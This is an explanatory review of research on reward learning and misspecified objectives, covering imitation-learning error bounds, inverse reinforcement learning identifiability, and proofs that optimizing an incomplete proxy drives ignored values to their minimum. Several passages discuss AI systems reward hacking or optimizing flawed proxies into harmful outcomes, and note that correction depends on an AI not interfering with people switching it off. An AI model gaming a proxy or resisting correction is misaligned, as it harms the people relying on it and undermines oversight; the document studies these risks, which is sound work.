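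*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a system errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as T²ε. The limit grows with the square of T because a longer run has both more chances to go wrong and more steps that one early mistake can spoil. With an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 10 mistakes over 100 steps and 40 over 200.

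Their remedy is called DAgger. The robot carries the tray using its current policy, and the waiter says what they would have done in each state the robot reached. The researchers add these answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat. The data come to represent the states that the robot itself visits.

The extra cost over T steps falls to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 2 and ε is again 0.001, the extra cost is about 0.2 over 100 steps and 0.4 over 200. But if the robot drops the tray, the waiter can't undo the damage by taking over. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T and DAgger loses its advantage. Like Christiano's argument about low stakes, the guarantee is useful only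 where people can recover from mistakes.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to language models that carry out long tasks. A teacher model supplies the correct action in situations the student has reached. Such training may matter even more when the expert's feedback is noisy. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), learning from fixed demonstrations can then depend exponentially on the length of the task, while training on the student's own attempts depends on it only polynomially. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that errors can also grow exponentially when a robot controls continuous movements, but at most quadratically in simpler settings with discrete choices.

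Errors don't always compound so badly. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that task length had a strong effect when simulated robots copied an expert, but compared this with earlier work on similar tasks that found little effect. The difference was that the robots in the earlier work could represent the expert's behaviour. This suggests that compounding may come less from too few demonstrations than from a learner that couldn't copy the expert exactly, however many demonstrations it saw.

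### Learned rewards that failed to train new policies

A learned reward can also depend on the policy that helped produce its data. Researchers often judged a learned reward by the policy they had trained alongside it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward for a simple grid world that trained policies almost as well as the true reward did, although the two gave significantly different scores. Many different rewards can lead to the same behaviour in one environment. In a new environment with an object that destroyed the goal, the learned reward would have sent the agent straight to that object.

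*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether learned rewards could train a new policy in the same environment. One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. While the robot trained, a program with access to the true reward compared 2,000 pairs of short clips of its movements, and the researchers repeatedly updated the learned reward to fit these comparisons. They then froze the learned reward, used it to train new policies from scratch and scored those policies by the true reward.

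The researchers varied the total amount of practice from one million to eight million steps, without changing the number of comparisons. For each amount, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward. More practice made the original policy better but the new policies worse. The researchers suggest that after long practice nearly all the clips showed good running, so the reward was learned from little data on the clumsy movements between poor and good running that a new policy has to get through.

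In a second experiment, an agent earned reward for staying in one half of a 20-by-20 grid, with a wall and a narrow gap between the halves. The original policies mostly stayed in the rewarded half, so the data contained few examples from the other half, and neural networks sometimes gave high scores to places there. When a single network supplied the reward, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned nearly nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging hardly affected the original policies, so testing only those would not have revealed the problem.

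These are old experiments on simple tasks, and the effect of longer practice didn't appear in a smaller grid. They show that a learned reward can be accurate enough for one policy but not for another in the same world, though they don't show that this is inevitable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed proxy and uses human preferences to learn a correction. New policies trained on the repaired rewards performed almost optimally in simulations of traffic, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The paper still recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, because much longer training may lead to states the correction doesn't cover.

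### Learning only what the choice depends on

If only some errors affect an AI's choice, people can save effort by correcting those errors first. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has time for only four moves, and two routes might be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, which lie on different routes. A method that tried to learn the whole reward equally well would ask about all four foods.

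The difference between the scores of two policies is

J(π₁, R) − J(π₂, R) = Σ [μ₁(s) − μ₂(s)] · R(s)

where μ is again the share of time that a policy spends in a state. If both spend the same share of time in a state, its reward cancels, and the robot can be completely wrong about it without choosing the worse policy. This is a weaker requirement than accuracy on every state the two policies visit.

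Lindner and colleagues use this to choose questions. Their system keeps track of which rewards fit the answers so far, samples several of them, and finds a good policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in score is most uncertain and asks the question that should reduce this uncertainty most.

In tests on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, the method led to less regret than methods that chose questions in other ways. After 20 questions, the regret was 2.4 for a swimming robot, compared with 11.8 to 13.3 for the other methods, and 2.2 for a four-legged robot, compared with 15 to 17.5. The learned rewards weren't necessarily more accurate overall, so the improvement came from being accurate where it mattered. The method took far more computation, about 40 hours per run instead of two or three. In a wider test on eight standard control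 tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than choosing questions at random in a few of them.

The robot can safely skip questions only if it is known which policies are available. If someone opened a gap in the wall, the robot could reach the pear and would have to decide whether to collect it without having asked about it. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward for use in other environments. They suggest choosing questions that help find good policies across a range of environments, but developers would then have to anticipate which environments to include.

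## Whether observed behaviour can settle values for new situations

Lindner and colleagues' robot could ask questions, but an AI often has to learn what people want by watching them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The hope is that this reward, unlike a record of the person's movements, will also apply in situations where nobody has watched them.

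*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this question to control theory in the 1960s and to economists who later tried to recover preferences from choices. It also cites a warning by the economist Robert Lucas that people change how they decide when government policy changes. A pattern that fits past decisions perfectly can therefore give bad predictions under a new policy.

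The main difficulty is that a large set of rewards fits any observed behaviour, which Ng and Russell (2000) call degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because every policy then scores the same and all are optimal. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero reward but gives no evidence that the chosen reward is the true one.

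### A locked door

A household robot watches a woman walk from her bedroom to the kitchen every morning. She can take four steps along the hall or six through the garden. A locked study lies between the two rooms. She always takes the hall.

Reward A explains this by giving her 10 for reaching the kitchen and subtracting 1 for each step. Reward B does the same but subtracts another 5 for crossing the study, where a model railway covers the floor.

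| Route | Steps | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Garden | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Study, if unlocked | 2 | 8 | 3 |

While the study stays locked, the two rewards agree about every route she could take, so watching her for another thousand mornings wouldn't help the robot choose between them. If B is the true reward and the robot has learned A, it will walk over the railway on the day someone unlocks the study. That route earns 3 and the hall would have earned 6, so the regret is 3. The robot's values were accurate in every reachable state until unlocking the door made new states reachable.

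The ambiguity does no harm if the robot only has to do well in the unchanged house. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their method performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by the expert's unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. A robot that divides its time exactly as the expert does earns the same score as the expert under any reward, but it can match the expert this way only where it has seen the expert act.

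Rohin Shah raised this kind of ambiguity in his exchange with Wentworth. He called it a real worry that a system could fit people's behaviour and still learn something else, such as a desire for influence, but he considered this only loosely related to whether human values are complex. The locked study supports this point, since reward B contains just three numbers.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

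Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, say that ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result for that purpose. For many kinds of data, they work out which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. They assume unlimited data, so observing for longer would not remove these ambiguities.

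If the woman always takes the best route, the robot learns most about the states she visits and less about the garden, which she could visit but doesn't. She might hate the garden or like it by up to 2 points, since the hall would still be at least as good. The robot learns nothing about the locked study. If she sometimes took worse routes, and took them less often the worse they were, her trips through the garden would show how much she liked it, but the robot would still learn nothing about the study.

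One ambiguity is harmless almost everywhere. It comes from the bonuses that cancel along the way, which researchers call *potential shaping*:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s, Φ gives each state an arbitrary number, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each reward count for less the later it comes. Let Φ be 3 for the hall and 0 elsewhere, with γ at 0.9. Walking into the hall then adds 2.7 to the reward. Walking out on the next step subtracts 3, which counts as 2.7 because it comes one step later, so the two cancel and the hall is as attractive as before. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, prove that shaping never changes which policy is best. They also prove that, without knowing more about the environment, the only other kind of change that is safe is multiplying all rewards by the same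 positive number.

A second ambiguity is harmless only while the environment's *dynamics*, the rules by which actions lead to new states, stay the same. Suppose a robot carries a vase across the kitchen and drops it one time in ten. The family's true reward is 1 for a safe arrival and −5 for a broken vase, an average of 0.4. A second reward gives 0 for a safe arrival and 4 for a broken vase, which also averages 0.4, so both rewards lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen. The family then lays a slippery floor, and the robot drops the vase half the time. Carrying it is now worth −2 by the true reward but 2 by the second, so a robot that learned the second reward would favour carrying vases.

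The second reward could have been wrong by any amount. Let x be the reward for a safe arrival and y the reward for a broken vase. From watching people in the old kitchen, the robot learns only that 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.4. For any number L, some choice of x and y satisfies that equation and also makes the average reward on the slippery floor, 0.5x + 0.5y, equal to L. For instance, if x is −24.5 and y is 224.5, carrying the vase is worth 0.4 on the old floor and 100 on the slippery one.

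Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, you can choose any average value for that action and find a reward that produces it while fitting the old data perfectly. They conclude that a very wide range of data sources, including demonstrations, can't guarantee good behaviour in a new environment. Most of these sources are enough to find the best policy if the environment stays fixed. The slippery floor made no new state reachable, so accuracy about reachable states depends on the dynamics as well as on the list of states.

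The theorem shows that a reward could go wrong, not how likely that is. A learner with any tendency to prefer unbroken vases would avoid the second reward. The proof also applies only when rewards depend on the result of an action. If the reward depends only on the present state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute among the results.

But that restriction makes potential shaping less safe. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward for actions can't attach the bonus to arriving in a state, so it has to attach it to the action that used to lead there. For example, suppose there is no discounting, and the robot earns 3 for going through the left-hand bedroom door and loses 3 for leaving the hall beyond it. If builders turn the space behind that door into a balcony, the robot can step out and back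 repeatedly, each time earning 3 and losing 2 for the two steps, for a net gain of 1. It never has to leave the hall, so it never loses the 3 and may never reach the kitchen.

### Watching people in more than one environment

Someone who walks into the hall might like the hall or might only want to reach the kitchen beyond it. Bricking up the kitchen door would help show which, because a person who still went into the hall would probably like being there.

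Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They assume a person who chooses better actions more often but might choose any action, and an observer who knows the exact probability of each choice. If the person can take any of 5 actions in each of 20 states, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The observed probabilities provide only 80 independent facts, since the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 20 numbers free, one for each state. Each corresponds to how good the person's prospects are from that state, which can't be determined from the choices alone.

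An observer can determine those 20 numbers by watching the same person in a second environment, or someone with the same reward but a different discount factor. The two cases must differ enough that no change in the person's prospects could explain both sets of choices. The observer would then know the reward in every state of the model, including states the person rarely entered, except for a constant added to every state, which doesn't affect any decision.

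*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) separates a person's lasting concerns, such as courtesy on the road, from the goal of the moment, such as parking the car. The AI designs each task by setting the momentary reward however it likes. In each state, it offers the person a choice between staying there and moving to a reference state worth 0. If the person stays when the momentary reward for staying is −0.3, the state must be worth at least 0.3 to them. The next task tests the midpoint of the remaining range. When values start out anywhere between −1 and 1, ten tasks narrow each one to a range of about 0.002. One series of tasks can test all the states together, so the number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of states.

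This strong result depends on two strong assumptions, that the person acts perfectly and that the AI can set up any task. The second doesn't hold in practice, because people can test what someone does with a model railway but can't put them in charge of a galaxy.

Amin and colleagues also consider an AI that has to take tasks as they come. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than some tolerance ε. Each such mistake lets the AI discard a slice of the rewards it had considered possible. If the reward has d unknown numbers, the AI makes at most

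2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, however many tasks it meets and even if an opponent picks them. With 10 numbers and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. No method can avoid making a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d in the worst case.

The AI in this second setting may never discover the person's reward. If it meets the same task every day, it learns only that task, which is enough until the task changes. The guarantee also assumes that people can notice and survive each mistake.

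### When the environments are nearly alike

Real observers see a limited number of choices, so they can only estimate the probabilities that Cao and colleagues take as known. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much difference this can make, using an example in which an agent moves between a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes next. In the second, one action taken in the bad state makes it slightly more likely to stay there.

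That slight effect satisfies the mathematical condition for identifying the reward from perfect knowledge. But an agent whose actions hardly matter behaves nearly the same way whatever its reward. A reward with the signs reversed, −1 for the good state and 0 for the bad one, therefore fits both sets of behaviour almost perfectly. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's third environment, the agent can choose to stay in the good state. An agent trained on the reversed reward tries to leave it and loses about 4.8 points, whereas staying there from the start would have earned 10.

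A measure of how different two environments are can replace the yes-or-no condition. If the environments differ enough and the learned reward makes the observed behaviour in both nearly optimal, that reward will transfer to any dynamics with only a small loss. Behaviour in a single environment supports a guarantee only for small changes to the dynamics. Both results assume that every state gets at least some minimum share of visits under any policy, so they don't apply to states that a policy might never reach, such as a locked room.

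Developers can also restrict the form of the reward. Fu and colleagues let it depend only on the present state and use a separate term to absorb any shaping. They prove that a learned reward of this form that explains the expert's behaviour leads to the best policy under all dynamics, provided the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment meets a technical condition. They also prove that, for the agents they study, a learned reward can lead to the right policy under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. In their simulations, state-only rewards still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after large changes in the dynamics, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

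Making the reward depend only on states makes some values hard to express, such as the refusal to lie that Carlsmith wants from an AI. Such a reward can't penalize a lie unless the description of the next state records that somebody told one. The restriction therefore works better for goals such as reaching a place than for the rules about conduct that his proposal relies on.

### Choosing where to watch

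Demonstrations take time, so it helps to know which environments would be most informative. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first observes the expert in each available environment in turn. It then picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and affect decisions in at least one of the environments.

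The loss in any new environment has a proven limit with two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second is a bias that more demonstrations can't reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the available environments reveals. For example, if the study is locked in every house a robot visits, the robot can't learn about the model railways kept there, however many people it watches walk to their kitchens.

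In one test, they generated sets of ten small environments, collected 100 demonstrations and measured the worst loss across 1,000 environments that the system hadn't seen. The ten environments were either about equally different from each other or unevenly different, with some nearly alike:

| How the demonstrations were used | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inferred from one environment | 0.18 | 0.24 |
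| Copying the expert from one environment | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Reward inferred from all ten in turn | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Reward inferred from chosen environments, without the opening round | 0.03 | 0.13 |

A reward inferred from behaviour in one environment transferred slightly worse than simply copying the behaviour. This weakens the usual reason for inferring rewards, at least when all the evidence comes from one environment. When the environments were equally different from one another, most of the improvement came from using a variety of them. Choosing them carefully helped mainly when many would have provided the same information.

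The method also needed fewer demonstrations in a set of 100 random mazes. Without the opening round, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. There the expert moved at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares.

All this took place in tiny simulated worlds. The expert's reward was a weighted sum of known features, and the system knew how randomly the expert acted. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to later work. They also describe recent work by researchers who accept the ambiguity and look for rewards that are robust to it. That approach seems more realistic when nobody can arrange an environment that would reveal the expert's reward.

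### Wrong models of human error

Every result so far depends on knowing how a person's choices relate to what they value. Researchers commonly assume that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. In a standard version of this assumption, someone who picks the better option 73% of the time values it about 1 unit more than the other, and someone who picks it 95% of the time values it about 3 units more. Skalse and colleagues point out that imperfect choices can therefore reveal more than perfect ones, which would show only which option was better. But the extra information depends heavily on people's mistakes following the assumed pattern exactly, and Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations rarely fit such models perfectly.

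A small mistake in the model can reverse the conclusion. For example, a man might value a biscuit at 5 and a proper meal at 8, but be impatient, discounting the future by a factor of 0.9 per step. The biscuit is ready now and the meal will take ten steps, so the meal is worth 8 × 0.9¹⁰ to him, or about 2.8, and he usually takes the biscuit. A robot sees how often he does this and correctly infers that he values the biscuit 2.2 more than the delayed meal. It also knows that he values biscuits at 5, but it assumes a discount factor of 0.99, so it concludes that a meal he could have immediately would be worth only 3.1 to him. When both are ready at once, the robot serves him the biscuit, although he would much rather have the meal.

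Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied such errors in general in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and concluded that even a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The guarantees of Villin and colleagues and of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still hold for imperfect experts, with an extra error that depends on how far the expert falls short. This offers some reassurance if people are nearly optimal by the model's standards. But by the robot's patient standards, the man with the biscuit gives up about 2.2 points every time, so the extra error could be large.

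Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a more basic problem in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Behaviour depends on both what someone wants and how they turn wants into actions, but an observer sees only the behaviour. A woman on a diet who eats cake every evening might want the cake and act sensibly. She might want to lose weight but have little self-control. Or she might hate cake and always choose whatever she likes least.

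The last explanation fits her behaviour as well as the first, though it sounds absurd. Reversing the sign of every score and then picking the lowest leads to the same choice as picking the highest original score. This is true in every environment, so showing the robot more houses would never help it tell the two explanations apart. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because reversing two signs adds very little to the length of a description. An accurate description of a person, including their biases and lapses, is probably much longer than either of these explanations.

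This ambiguity doesn't stop a robot from predicting what the woman will do, but it can badly mislead a robot that tries to help her. A robot that believed she hated cake and always acted against her own interests would throw the cake away, while one that believed she acted sensibly would bake her another. To choose between these beliefs, the robot needs some assumption about which human actions are mistakes. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and an AI might learn them from what people say and write about their regrets. This evidence is useful, but the AI must still judge when to believe what people say about themselves.

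### When people have no settled answer

The theorems also assume that a true reward exists in the new situation, even if nobody can discover it. Wei Dai doubts that one always does. In the comments on Grace's post, he wrote that he worried less about values being complex or fragile than about *ignorance of values*. He argued that people don't know what they really value, especially in unfamiliar situations they may face in the future, so designers can't specify it and an AI can't simply learn it.

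One suggestion is to have the AI learn how people would like to settle such questions. Dai replied that people don't have a complete answer to that either. He thinks finding out which ways of deliberating would lead to good outcomes is a large and very hard project in philosophy and social science.

Scott Alexander compares moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track, and the comparison fits this problem too. An observer who has seen only the shared stretch can't tell which line a person is on. The person may not know either, because their ordinary choices never required them to pick one. In the locked house, the woman knew how she felt about the railway and the robot didn't. If she had never settled the question herself, the robot could know everything she knows and still lack an answer.

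Ventilators raised a question about death that no record of doctors' earlier behaviour could have settled. For most of history, a person who stopped breathing soon lost their heartbeat and all brain function too, so nobody needed to say which of these mattered most in deciding whether someone was dead. With a ventilator, someone could have a beating heart and no working brain, and doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether that person was alive. People still disagree about parts of the answer.

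Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*. People form preferences using a simplified picture of the world, and when that picture stops working, its concepts can lose their clear meaning. He thinks a safe AI will need to notice this and extend the concepts in ways people would accept. That is harder than identifying a reward, because several extensions may fit everything people have ever said or done, and choosing one may partly create the value rather than discover it.

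An AI doesn't always have to make that choice. It could leave the matter to people, or act so that they can still decide later. Turner gives the example of someone who isn't sure whether apples or bananas are better and so keeps some of each. An AI that doesn't know whether the family would mind losing an old tree can build the shed somewhere else. To do this, it needs to know much less about the family's values than it would to rank every possible garden.

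Leaving options open has limits, however. Turner reports a proof that an AI with no idea which of many goals is right can't guarantee more than half of the value it could have achieved for that goal. In the simplest case, a field has room for one orchard, and the AI doesn't know whether the owner wants only apples or only bananas. If it plants apples, it achieves nothing for an owner who wants bananas. If it tosses a coin, it achieves half the possible value on average. Waiting avoids the loss only if the field will still be available next year.

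Deferring also requires the AI to recognize that a question is open. The robot that learned reward A had no uncertainty to resolve about the study, since A gave a definite score for crossing it. It would have needed to keep reward B as a second candidate and detect that the two rewards conflicted once the door was unlocked. Even then, the people it asked might have no view yet and might form one based on how it worded the question. An AI that asked about brain death in terms of "keeping a body warm" would probably get a different answer from one that spoke of "a patient whose heart is still beating".

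## How the required accuracy grows with power and options

Unlocking the study gave the robot a new option, which made a previously harmless mistake matter. An AI can also go wrong without new options if it gets better at finding the highest-scoring state among those it could already reach. People often describe both changes as an AI becoming more powerful, but the two affect the accuracy it needs differently.

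### Harder search and more options

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. Two trains are approaching, and each switch can send one of them straight on or make it turn. People most want both trains to go straight, which is worth 0.9. If only the second train turns, the result is worth 0.7, and if only the first turns, 0.4. If both turn, they crash, which is worth 0. The AI agrees about the first three results but gives the crash a score of 1.

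The paper, from the group Dovetail Research, also includes a formula for search that can be weak or strong. The AI changes the probability of each state x in proportion to

p(x) · e^(k · g(x))

where p(x) is the probability before the AI acts, g(x) is the AI's score, and k is its optimization power. When k is 0, nothing changes. As k grows, the AI moves more of the probability to the state it scores highest.

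Suppose a crash starts with a probability of 1% and the other three results start with 33% each. The table shows the average true reward as the AI searches harder. In the last column, a mechanical lock stops both trains from turning, and the other three results start equally likely.

| Optimization power k | True reward if a crash is possible | True reward with the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
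| 10 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Without the lock, harder search helps at first, because the AI mostly replaces slow routes with the fast one. As the search gets harder still, the AI increasingly chooses the crash, because it scores the crash slightly higher than the fast route. The chance of a crash is about 7% when k is 10 and 82% when k is 50. With the lock, harder search only helps, even though the AI's values are just as wrong.

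Removing the lock adds a single state. This lowers the average true reward from 0.87 to 0.81 when k is 10, and from 0.90 to 0.16 when k is 50. The harm from a new option therefore depends on how hard the AI searches, and the harm from searching harder depends on which options the AI has.

### Which errors survive a search

John Wentworth asked a question that covers both changes, in the same exchange with Turner as the toy model of small moves away from the best state. Let u be the true reward, u′ a flawed version of it, and S the set of states that the constraints allow. The AI picks the state w′ in S with the highest value of u′. Wentworth asked which errors in u′ leave u(w′) close to the highest value of u in S. Harder search brings the AI closer to w′, while new abilities make S larger. He hoped for a compact rule about which errors preserve value under which constraints. Turner liked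 the formulation but hadn't decided whether there were good theorems to find.

In that model, people lose ½λd² from a move of distance d, so a given move does little harm in a direction they barely care about, where λ is small. But the AI also moves farther when λ is small. Suppose its values are correct except for a small bonus, e, for each unit it moves in one direction. It will keep moving until the next step would lose more value than the bonus adds, which happens at a distance of e/λ. People then lose e²/(2λ), which is larger when λ is smaller.

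If e is 0.1 and λ is 10, the AI moves 0.01 units and people lose 0.0005. If λ is only 0.01, the AI moves 10 units and people lose 0.5, a thousand times as much. The same bonus does more harm in the direction people care about less, because the AI moves further in that direction. If something else stops it after 2 units, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.02.

A family may hardly care where in the living room the sofa stands, so a robot that slightly prefers it near the window does no real harm. If the robot could put the sofa anywhere in the country, the same slight preference might be a nuisance, and we could infer little about how serious a nuisance from the family's indifference about the living room. Wentworth's picture is a reason to tolerate errors in unimportant directions only if constraints keep the AI from moving far.

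### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves results about one kind of error, a proxy that omits something people value. It describes each state of the world by a list of numbers called *attributes*, each of which has a minimum. People prefer more of every attribute, but a resource limit stops all of them from rising together. The proxy rises with some attributes and ignores at least one.

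"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the AI's optimization settles on a state, every attribute left out of its objective is at its minimum there. If one weren't, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and get a higher score. This is a precise version of Russell's remark about variables that an objective leaves out.

Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true reward is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a cap that represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

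Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of them can fall below 0. If the AI treats the two attributes in each pair alike, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

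The proxy rises throughout. The true reward reaches the best possible total halfway along and then falls below where it started.

An ignored attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the result must be bad. Their main condition is *compactness*. For any level of true reward, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either below that level or impossible under the resource limit, leaving aside the attributes' minimums. The condition typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less, or takes more resources, than the one before.

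If compactness holds, optimizing the proxy will reduce true reward to any given level or below, however terrible, provided the minimum of an ignored attribute is low enough. Without compactness, there is no such guarantee. Compactness fails for the family that valued cleaning plus heating, c + h, because the robot could swap one unit of heating for one of cleaning indefinitely without making the family worse off.

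Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two ways to avoid the loss. In one, the AI keeps every ignored attribute unchanged, so any increase in a suitable proxy also increases the true reward. They concede that this is hard to achieve when nobody has a list of the ignored attributes.

In the other, people inspect the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the AI off. If an AI would destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient AI, which lowers an ignored attribute only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as how much the true reward rises for each unit of resources spent on it. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, then small increases in the proxy also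 increase the true reward.

In the example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right proxy for that moment. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and people should stop the AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the world converges to the best possible state if people can repeatedly pick the most and least sensitive attributes and the AI trades between those two while holding the others fixed.

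This gives Grace's case for correction some mathematical support. The people in the model only need a proxy that is accurate near the current state, not everywhere. But they must know which attributes matter most in each state the AI reaches, and the AI must not interfere with their corrections or change the world faster than they can respond.

### When optimizing a proxy makes things worse than before

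The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, accepts that ignored attributes fall to their minimum but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for harm. In Neth's example, x is the amount of happiness in the world and y is the amount of beauty. The true reward is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Neither can fall below 0, and the resource limit is

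2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Each additional unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the last. The best state has happiness (x) and beauty (y) both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximizes x gives up all the beauty, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, but a small gain if it started at (2, 2), with a total of 4.

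Compactness doesn't depend on the world's starting state, so it can't settle whether people end up worse off than they began. Harm is guaranteed only if the minimum is also low enough. In Neth's example, a minimum of 0 is not low enough to guarantee harm to people who started at (2, 2). *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), an early version of the proofs, describes compactness as the key criterion, while the later paper lists the low minimum alongside it.

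In another way, compactness is too strict, because it rules out any true reward that has a limit to how bad things can get. Converting x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states would violate compactness, but the AI would still give up all the beauty and people would still prefer the balanced state.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every best reachable state, at least one ignored feature is above its minimum.
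- *Actual Balance*: some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and every reachable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Under Minimal Balance, the AI can't end up in a best state, because it drives every ignored feature to its minimum. Under Actual Balance, it ends up in a worse state than the one it started in. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only for (3, 3). Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking, so people don't have to put exact numbers on value for either condition.

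Neth also measures the loss against two baselines. From either start, the proxy leaves people about 2.4 worse off than the best reachable state would. Compared with doing nothing, it leaves them 1.75 worse off from (3, 3) and 0.25 better off from (2, 2). If the loss from measuring beauty would be less than 2.4, people would do better to measure it and maximize the true reward.

Actual Balance is a more relevant condition than compactness, but it is also closer to the conclusion it supports. To accept it, one must already believe that no gain in the measured features could make up for losing the ignored one. Neth's reason for accepting it is that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. The condition is plausible for a university department that maximizes publications, since no quantity of worthless papers would amount to good research. It is harder to judge for an AI that could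 multiply the available resources.

Neth also doubts that people could carry out the repair that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. People would have to measure every feature and how much it matters, but they were using a proxy because they couldn't do that. A more modest strategy is to stop the AI whenever things seem to be getting worse, which only requires people to know the direction of change. Even that may be difficult, because the harm may appear late or have other causes, and the AI has to let people switch it off.

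### More resources or more ways to do harm

Neth keeps the resource limit at 20. The table below extends the example by changing the limit while the AI continues to maximize x:

| Resource limit | Total the AI achieves | Shortfall from the best total | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 79% |
| 20 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 56% |

As resources grow, people miss out on more of what they could have had, but they end up better off. With a limit of 1,000, even those who started at (3, 3) gain from the proxy, so Actual Balance no longer holds. The share of the best total that they get approaches one half but never falls below it.

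*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws on economists' work about employees who neglect whatever their employer can't measure, and concludes that the severity of reward hacking increases without bound. If severity means the distance from the best possible outcome, this is true in Neth's example. But an increase in that distance doesn't show that people are worse off than before.

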